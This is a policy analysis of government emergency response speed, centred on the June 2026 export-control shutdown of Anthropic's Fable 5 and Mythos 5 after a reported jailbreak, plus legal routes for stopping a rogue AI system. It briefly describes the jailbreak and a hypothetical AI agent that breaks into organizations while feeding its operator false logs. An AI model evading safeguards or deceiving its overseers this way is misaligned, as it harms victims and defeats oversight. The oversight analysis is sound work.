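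In December 2022 the House select committee that investigated the attack found "no evidence that the delay was intentional", according to *Guard Deployment Wasn't Intentionally Delayed on Jan. 6, House Committee Finds* (2022). It thought that civilian leaders at the Pentagon had probably misunderstood one another. House Republicans have since reopened the question. The Committee on House Administration's *DoD Inspector General Concealed January 6 Evidence* (2024) alleges that some witnesses never made statements the inspector general attributed to them. In March 2026 the House Select Subcommittee on January 6 (2026) asked for a corrected report, noting McCarthy's testimony that one of his staff made the two calls. The subcommittee blamed the earlier restrictions for "command paralysis", during which McCarthy traveled to police headquarters to draft a plan at the height of the riot.

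The disputed order accounts for only 33 minutes. Even if Walker is right about everything else, Miller's final approval came 163 minutes after the first request, which is 77% of the total. Most of the delay therefore occurred above Walker in the chain of command, whether the reason was caution, confusion or worry about appearances. As with Lehman Brothers, it is hard to tell afterwards how much the rules held officials back and how much officials were reluctant to act.

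### The Boeing 737 MAX

The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an order that takes effect immediately if he finds an emergency affecting air safety. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), which grounded the 737 MAX, is about a page and a half long. It let planes already in the air finish their flights. The grounding took a few hours at most to authorize and carry out.

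The US Federal Aviation Administration took more than three days to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX had crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. On Sunday 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. In both crashes a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, flight control software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

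On Monday the FAA told other countries that the MAX could keep flying. By Tuesday China, Britain, France, Germany and others had grounded it, but that evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said his agency had found no basis for doing the same. Wallace reports in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation* that engineers at the office overseeing Boeing had recommended a grounding because the two crashes looked similar. One engineer drafted an estimate that put the risk at 13 times the FAA's guideline. An official said this implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, the NZ Herald reported. Managers never reviewed the draft, because it lacked detailed flight data.

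Much of the evidence that changed the FAA's mind came from Boeing. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, says that on an urgent call on Wednesday morning, Boeing showed Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, the paths of both flights laid over each other. Boeing also told him about a part from the wreckage which showed that the wing flaps had been up, as they must be for MCAS to switch on. Bahrami went straight to Elwell's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet. *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes* (Miller and Gillies, 2019) reports that the FAA did so at 3 p.m., hours after Canada had joined some 40 other countries in barring the plane.

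In December 2018 the FAA calculated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life. It let airlines keep flying the plane while Boeing redesigned the software, and the second crash came 132 days after the first. Bahrami told the committee that he hadn't known about the risk analysis. For that analysis, the FAA assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly if MCAS misfired. In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result.

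### Why officials didn't use their powers

Unclear command was the most damaging problem in the responses to Hurricane Katrina and the 2021 attack on the Capitol. At the Capitol, William Walker, who commanded the D.C. National Guard, needed approval from Army Secretary Ryan McCarthy, who needed approval from Acting Defense Secretary Christopher Miller. Someone had to explain the request again at each step. The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001 was also lost as it passed down the chain of command. During Katrina, President Bush had more freedom to act than Miller's subordinates had in 2021, but he spent days seeking an agreement with Louisiana's governor, Kathleen Blanco, that he didn't legally need.

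Officials also feared overreacting, and such fears often come from the previous emergency. In June 2020 the army drew heavy criticism after a National Guard helicopter flew low over protesters in Washington. Seven months later its leaders had good reason to avoid new images of soldiers facing a crowd. The select committee also recognized that some at the Pentagon worried Trump might order troops to help him overturn the election.

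The FAA depended on Boeing, the company it regulated, for information. Boeing had the engineers, the test results and an investigator at the crash site, so the FAA learned some things only when Boeing chose to share them. Other countries avoided this problem by grounding the plane before anyone had proved a link. The Hugging Face breach suggests that a government facing an AI incident would probably depend on the developer even more.

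The testing failure differs from the other cases because the emergency rules themselves prevented people from acting. Lawyers usually check what an emergency declaration allows an official to do, but they should also check what it forbids everyone else from doing, since a declaration meant to speed up a response may stop people who were already helping.

Most of these officials were also using procedures for the first time. In 2005 the catastrophe annex had never been used in a real disaster, and McCarthy was drafting a plan during the riot. The Hill's *Pentagon watchdog raises questions over retired DC Guard commander's account* reports that the inspector general who cleared the Pentagon still recommended that it consider a plan for major civil disturbances in Washington, and that other agencies get training in how to ask it for help. Britain's first lockdown was also improvised. The FAA's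 controllers did better on 11 September partly because they routinely stopped regional traffic.

### Was some of the delay prudent?

The FAA's delay is the easiest to defend. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* quotes a later inspector general's review, which found that the agency received raw flight data on the Monday but could not properly compare it with the Lion Air data. Some early information suggested that MCAS had not caused the second crash. The FAA acted within hours of getting the evidence it was waiting for. The inspector general found that the agency had followed its usual process, but called that process outdated.

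The engineer's draft gives a rough idea of what the wait risked. If the chance of another accident was 25% over 60 days and the risk was constant, the chance over three days was

1 − 0.75^(3/60) ≈ 1.4%

American airlines also flew only 74 of the world's 387 MAX planes, so their share of this risk was smaller. Over the 132 days between the two crashes, the same rate would give

1 − 0.75^(132/60) ≈ 47%

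The second figure is probably too high, because the engineer knew about the second crash when making the estimate. Still, the months after the first crash were far more dangerous than the three days after the second. Even the three-day delay is hard to justify completely, since a short grounding would have been easy to reverse. In 2013 the FAA had grounded another new Boeing, the 787, within about a day of a second battery failure, although nobody had died.

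The FDA's caution about tests also had a purpose. After it repeatedly loosened its rules that spring, many poor tests gave people wrong results, Fierce Biotech reports. A better policy earlier in February might have been to let experienced laboratories start testing at once and check their results afterwards, roughly what the FDA allowed on 29 February.

The delay at the Capitol is harder to defend because Miller and McCarthy, unlike the FAA, were not waiting for evidence that would have settled the matter. Concern that Trump might misuse the military was a good reason to be suspicious of an order from the White House, but this request came from the police chief defending Congress. They could have moved Walker's troops close to the Capitol while they worked out the plan, and sent them back if the police regained control.

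## The ordered shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

The US government acted against two AI models in June 2026 much faster than it had against the Boeing 737 MAX. Anthropic, the developer of Claude Fable 5, took it and a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, offline for all users worldwide within about a day of officials hearing of a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. The US government had never before limited the release of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

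Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to block such uses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations for defending their own systems.

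### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had researchers test Fable 5 in the days after its release. They found a way around some of the safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of the jailbreak almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday during a call with the White House about something else, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

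Most of the times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon describes the flaw to officials |
| Friday 12 June, morning | Officials press Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, by their account |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
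| 5:21 p.m. | A letter from the Commerce Department arrives |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access |

If Amazon's call came at 8 p.m., and officials had settled on a shutdown by the time they set the deadline, the response divides as follows:

| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| Decision | 17 hours |
| Authorization | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| Implementation | 4 hours 39 minutes |
| Total from Amazon's report | 26 hours |

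The 8 p.m. start is a guess, because the accounts say only that Amazon called in the evening or at night, and Jassy may have raised the matter earlier that day. Detection is harder to time, but the researchers were testing a model released on Tuesday, so officials probably heard of the flaw less than three days after anyone found it. Even with the longest possible detection stage, the whole response took less than four days.

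The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5, while Herrera and Nolan's source says the ultimatum came without warning. If the official is right, part of the 17 hours went to negotiation, and the government had made its decision well before 1 p.m. If Anthropic had complied by the end of the 90 minutes, users would have lost access seven and a half hours sooner.

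### The is-informed letter

The government used export control law, which requires a license to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 grants this power, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through regulations. BIS usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list or writing a new rule, which takes time.

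An is-informed letter avoids that delay. BIS writes privately to a single company, which then needs a license for the transactions the letter describes. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

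Few people need to approve an is-informed letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but they don't have to sign off on these letters. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed any (S&P Global, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required the company to get a license before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter had no end date. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds. The first is a section of the 2018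 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

In principle, Americans could have kept using both models, but the deemed-export rule was an obstacle. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. US citizens, permanent residents and certain people with protected status don't count as foreign.

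If a company in San Francisco shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa, U.S. law treats this as an export to Canada, and the company may need a license. A company can check the passports of a few hundred engineers, but checking the nationality of Fable 5's users would have been much harder because Anthropic had released it to hundreds of millions of people.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, points out that customers of an online service typically register with little more than an email address and can disguise their location with commercial software. Even accurate locations would not have been enough, since the order covered foreigners living in the United States. The letter took effect at once, so Anthropic could comply in time only by cutting off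 everyone.

The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that controlling the model this way could have locked out some of the researchers needed to repair it.

Officials may not have wanted a ban limited to foreigners. They had asked Anthropic on Friday to take the models down altogether, but export control law gave them no direct way to order that.

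### Why it took only a day

Officials had been watching Anthropic's models for months. The company first shared a Mythos model with selected organizations in April, and Bessent had been leading the administration's response because of the danger that AI-powered cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Trust had already suffered because Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report therefore reached people who already thought the model was dangerous and had a particular legal power in mind. Similarly, much of the legal work for Carter's freeze on Iranian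 assets came before the news that prompted the order.

The government also had to contact only one company. Anthropic offered Fable 5 through its own website and three outside cloud platforms, but it could switch off the model for every customer, and no customer had a copy to keep running.

Anthropic was also willing to obey. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, called the order a misunderstanding, but the company complied. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and would not have wanted criminal penalties.

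The 26 hours are the minimum for switching off a hosted model whose developer cooperates. We can infer little from them about how long it would take to stop a model that has copied itself elsewhere, or one whose developer refuses or is abroad. In this case the danger was that people might misuse the model, and the model did nothing to resist the shutdown. The government learned of the flaw from a company that happened to be testing the model and happened to have a call with the White House.

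A company may be able to switch off a model in much less than the 4 hours 39 minutes that implementation took. Amodei and his colleagues were still arguing with officials after they learned that controls were coming, and nobody has said how long the technical work took.

### How serious was the flaw?

Officials thought the flaw was serious. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or take the model down. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness".

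iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, reports that Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence users would get the models. The letter didn't mention the flaw. When a member of Congress asked about Jassy's role, Kessler replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call", and said the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

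Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow. It said the government had supplied only verbal evidence, and that the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Before the release, the US government, a British government institute and private testers had worked with Anthropic, together spending thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. A source close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

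Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

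Over the following weeks, Anthropic tested its claim and reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in this result, but the findings are specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing comparable. If the results are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers, who could have used Kimi K2.7 instead.

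That doesn't settle whether acting on Friday was reasonable. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests that a government might apply. The first is whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do, and Anthropic's evidence is a good answer to it. The second is only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second test, because a government can't take an ability back once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. An official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, which would satisfy either test. But what mattered was whether the flaw gave people access to abilities at that level, and Anthropic says that it did not.

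Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the speed of the order, arguing that officials should stop the export first and examine the technical merits later. This is persuasive for the first night, when officials had an alarming report from a credible company and hadn't had time to compare other models, but less so for the second week. Comparing a few models on a few vulnerabilities need not take long, and the harm to users and defenders grew every day the models stayed off.

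### Was using the model an export?

Whether Commerce had the power to issue the order depends largely on what a person receives when a chatbot answers a question, because the regulations control releases of technology and source code. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes either on in speech or writing.

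The letter required a license whether the Canadian engineer was an Anthropic employee or a customer. If she works at Anthropic and can open the file of model weights, she has access to the technology itself, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest case for export controls. A customer only types questions and reads the replies, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on those opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law didn't cover it.

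The government has two possible answers. One relies on distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains a new model on the replies. If foreign laboratories can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access starts to look like slowly transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would work, because the regulations treat a similar case differently. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code.

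The other answer, which Rozenshtein raises, is that some replies are controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, so a reply that explained how to build such software might qualify. That would support a narrower order than Lutnick's, which named the two models rather than particular replies. To justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous replies, which is disputed.

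The order's reach is another weakness. The military intelligence regulation concerns a short list of countries, but the order covered every foreigner anywhere, including citizens of American allies. Mayer Brown thinks the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on those grounds. In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

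Free speech is also a difficulty, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The regulations also exempt software already in wide circulation. The government could reply that Anthropic never published the model and only let people use it. But it would then be conceding that customers received a service and not the technology, which would weaken its main argument.

Rozenshtein calls the authority for the order "plausible", while Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Their views differ less than they seem to. Commerce had a statute and an established procedure to rely on, and could make a respectable case for controlling the weights. Its case for controlling ordinary use, which the shutdown stopped, was much weaker.

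No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order. It dropped the case once the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The legal doubts did not slow the order because, as with the emergency tariffs, it was in force long before any judge could rule on it.

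### Eighteen days offline

Imposing the controls took 26 hours, and removing them took about 17 times as long.

| Date in June and July | Event | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Senior technical staff from Anthropic have arrived in Washington | 2 |
| 16 June | The first round of talks ends without agreement | 4 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 again | 14 |
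| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models | 18 |
| 1 July | The public gets Fable 5 back | 19 |

According to press accounts, officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts and Anthropic think this is impossible for any current model, so the two sides had to agree on a lower standard. Amodei, who had clashed with the administration over military use of the company's models, stepped back from the talks. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick instead.

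Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to stay offline for more than two weeks while Anthropic improved the safeguards.

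The first relaxation, on 26 June, covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on how to release future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could bring the controls back if the company broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

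These terms go well beyond repairing one flaw. The order began as an emergency measure but became a way to bargain over Anthropic's later releases. This was possible partly because the order had no expiry date and no public conditions for lifting it.

The shutdown order also affected companies that had not received one. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that made early government access to such models voluntary. In July, a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models.

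## Which existing legal powers could be used against an AI crisis, and how fast

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey of US legal powers by the research group LawAI, put the Defense Production Act first, followed by export controls and IEEPA. It concluded that existing law could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. The ranking looks quite different for a crisis, in which the government needs a narrower power to stop one system quickly.

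### Export letters, IEEPA and the DPA

Export control letters have the best record so far. The LawAI memorandum points out that they take legal effect immediately, as one did in August 2022 when it restricted the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China and Russia.

The government can send a letter to any American developer without declaring an emergency. But a letter shut down Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. A company that had checked its customers' nationality could cut off foreign users and keep the model running for everyone else, which would be little help if the model was out of control on an American customer's account.

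An IEEPA order also takes effect immediately, and it binds the company's banks and suppliers, so it can work even if the company refuses to cooperate. But IEEPA requires a foreign threat, and an accident in an American data center might not count as one. The president could try to use the national emergency declared over hacking in 2015, but that covers only attacks that come from abroad or are directed by people abroad. It might cover attacks by copies of the AI running on foreign servers, but probably not attacks by the original in the American data center.

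The DPA is a poor fit for an AI crisis because Congress wrote it to make companies produce things. According to the memorandum, the government could still use it to allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or to order a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. It could also claim priority on a cloud company's computers, which might displace the system it wanted to stop. LawAI thought such uses unlikely, since the Biden administration had not used the allocation power even during the pandemic. The Act might also have lapsed again by the time the government needed it.

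### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the nearest thing in American law to an internet kill switch. Lawyers also call it section 606, its number in Title 47 of the U.S. Code. Its two main emergency powers, one over radio and the other over wired networks, have different triggers.

After proclaiming any national emergency, the president can use the radio power to close radio stations and any device that emits electromagnetic radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and "is suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Congress settled this wording in 1951 to stop an enemy from navigating by American signals. The LawAI memorandum argues that "device" could arguably cover most servers and data centers, because computers emit radiation in that range. But a court would probably doubt this reading, because servers don't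 seem suitable as navigational aids at that distance.

The wire power, which Congress added seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, fits a data center much better. The president may close "any facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment or have a government department run it. Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* interprets this as covering the wired networks that carry internet service. But the trigger is narrower, because the president must proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. That would be easy to argue if a hostile government had released the AI system. An accident at an American laboratory is not a war in any ordinary sense, although the Act doesn't define its terms.

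Either power would be quick to invoke. Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* reports that Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that the law requires no advance notice to Congress. The president needs only to issue a proclamation and an order, and can delegate the details to the head of the White House science office.

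Enforcement is weaker. A company that willfully disobeys normally faces a fine of at most $5,000, a trivial sum for a large AI developer, although the people responsible can also go to prison for up to a year. If the government takes over a facility, it must pay the owners. An owner who rejects the sum gets 75% of it and can sue for more.

Lawyers disagree about how far these powers extend. VOX-Pol's *The Law that Could Allow Trump to Shut Down the U.S. Internet* quotes a 2010 Senate report stating that the section lets a president take over wire communications, and JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls the powers sweeping. West, writing in a Georgetown national security law journal, thinks most scholars reached that conclusion too hastily. She argues that current law is wholly inadequate for isolating computers or parts of a network during a massive cyberattack.

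For an AI crisis, West seems closer to the truth. The text supports closing communications facilities in wartime, but it is a clumsy basis for switching off particular computers in peacetime. There is also no useful precedent, because no president appears to have used either power against computers. President Franklin Roosevelt did use the radio power three days after Pearl Harbor, in an order on the use and control of radio stations, although the LawAI memorandum says that no president ever has.

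### Emergency orders over the grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a dangerous AI system fast. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid were not written for a customer that might need to be disconnected urgently because of what its computers were doing to people thousands of miles away.

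The energy secretary has emergency powers, but Congress designed them to keep electricity flowing. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can order temporary connections of power plants and transmission lines during a war or an emergency. In 2025, the department claimed an emergency and used this power to stop the Campbell coal plant in Michigan from closing, although state and federal regulators had already found that the region didn't need the plant. Klass and Owen (2026) call the order unprecedented in *The President and the Power Grid*.

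The Campbell order suggests that officials can interpret the word "emergency" broadly. The section allows orders to connect facilities and to generate and deliver electricity. It would be harder to interpret it as allowing an order to stop delivering electricity to one customer, which is close to the opposite.

Congress added a second power in 2015. *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, a 2018 study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, explains that once the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order power companies to protect or restore the grid's reliability. The power applies only when attacks on the companies' systems are under way or imminent. If an AI system were attacking the grid from a known data center, disconnecting the data center might count as protecting the grid, but the power would not cover an attack on hospitals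 or banks. For cyberattacks, the statute also requires a "malicious" act, and nobody knows whether a court would apply that word to software acting on its own.

The Brown paper lists six responses in order: monitoring, revoking the system's passwords and network access, switching off the model, closing the facility, forcing network companies to disconnect it, and cutting the power. Cutting the power comes last partly because backup generators can keep a data center running. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for forcing network companies to disconnect a facility as ill-suited, untested or both.

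The main concern is a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In a catastrophe, a government might simply ignore the legal obstacles. President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, although no statute authorized it. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. Gaps in the law would probably delay officials most in a crisis that was serious but not obviously catastrophic.

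### CISA's emergency directives

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can order federal agencies to protect their computer systems. It may issue an emergency directive as soon as it knows of or reasonably suspects a substantial threat.

In December 2020 researchers discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in network software from SolarWinds. On the night the news broke, 13 December, CISA issued a directive ordering agencies to disconnect or power down the affected software immediately and to report back by noon the next day. In early 2024 CISA gave agencies about 48 hours to disconnect remote-access products made by Ivanti.

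These response times are fast for a government, but the directives bind only civilian federal agencies. They don't cover Pentagon or intelligence agency systems, and they don't bind private companies, though companies often follow CISA's advice voluntarily. CISA could probably get a dangerous model off most civilian government networks within a day or two, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

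### The supply-chain-risk designation

Two statutes let the government exclude a technology supplier as a national security risk, and the Pentagon used both against Anthropic in early March 2026, after the company refused Hegseth's terms for using Claude. The dates below come from the court rulings, briefs by Anthropic (2026) and Industry Trade Associations (2026), and a MeriTalk news report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the president's order |
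|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | 0 |
| 3 March | Defense Secretary Hegseth signs the formal designation | 4 |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California | 10 |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the designation under the first statute | 27 |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the one under the second | 40 |
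| 27 August | The California court rules the first designation unlawful | 181 |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second | 210 |

The ban's first effects came within hours of Trump announcing it on social media at 3:47 p.m. on a Friday. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude that day, and the agency that runs a shared AI service for the government suspended Anthropic's models. Both steps came before Hegseth had signed anything formal. A president needs no special emergency power to tell agencies to stop using a product, although the court later found that this order and the designation were unlawful retaliation for the company's speech.

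The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, which it used for military work. Governments may therefore be slowest to switch off a model where they depend on it most.

Both statutes require a written finding that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that milder measures aren't reasonably available. They define the risk differently, which helps explain why Anthropic won one case and lost the other. The first statute covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The California court found that Anthropic didn't fit that description, and that the government had no real basis for thinking it would tamper with its models. The second statute covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that restrictions built into Claude had more than once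 stopped it from doing what government users asked.

The second statute would be more useful in an emergency. An agency must normally warn the supplier and hear its reply before acting, but it can postpone both steps if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action. The ruling may not be final, since Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

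Neither statute lets the government shut down a model for the public. The Justice Department conceded in court that military contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a law firm's summary. The California case also showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, so an order to Anthropic would not have been enough if officials had wanted those copies off in June.

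### Emergency injunctions

A court order is slower to get than a letter from the Commerce Department, but harder to ignore. Under the federal rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if specific facts show that someone will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before a hearing is possible. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. The government needs a preliminary injunction for a longer ban, and it must notify the company first. The judge considers who is likely to win, whether the harm would be irreparable, which side would suffer more, and the public interest.

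Courts have used restraining orders against harmful software. In February 2010 a federal judge in Virginia ordered that 277 internet domains be cut off because criminals were using them to control a network of infected computers called Waledac. Microsoft, which had asked for the order, reported within three days that it had severed the connections to most of those computers. In April 2011 the Justice Department got an order that let it take over the servers of another network, Coreflood, and send the infected computers a command to stop running the harmful software.

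Those defendants were anonymous criminals who never came to court. An AI company would have lawyers in court within hours, and the judge might want to hear them. Anthropic waited 17 days for its injunction in California, which was quick for a contested case but would be far too slow if a model was breaking into hospital networks.

The government also has to show that the company is breaking some law, because a judge can't ban a product merely for being dangerous. The LawAI memorandum suggests using the ban on unfair business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The FTC can act on harm that is likely but hasn't happened yet, and in past settlements it has made companies delete models trained on illegally collected data. State attorneys general enforce similar laws. The memorandum also reports doubts that consumer protection law is suited to national security threats,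 and a judge might share those doubts if asked to use it against a runaway AI system.

Evidence could be an even bigger problem. In one scenario from the Brown paper, a mid-sized company runs an AI agent that breaks into a few hundred organizations while feeding the company false logs, so even an honest company would tell the judge that its records showed nothing wrong.

If the government persuades a judge, the order binds the company and anyone who knows about the order and is acting with the company. Judges can also require outsiders to help under the All Writs Act, which the FBI relied on against Apple, though that case showed that they may refuse. A company that disobeys is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose fines that grow daily or jail its executives. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown if companies won't act voluntarily.

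### Governors

State governors can act as quickly as a president. California's governor can proclaim a state of emergency when there is a disaster or extreme peril to people or property, and the statute lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause. The governor can then exercise all of the state's police power in the affected area and commandeer private property, for which the state must pay. On 19 March 2020, Governor Gavin Newsom used the state's emergency law to order Californians to stay at home, effective immediately.

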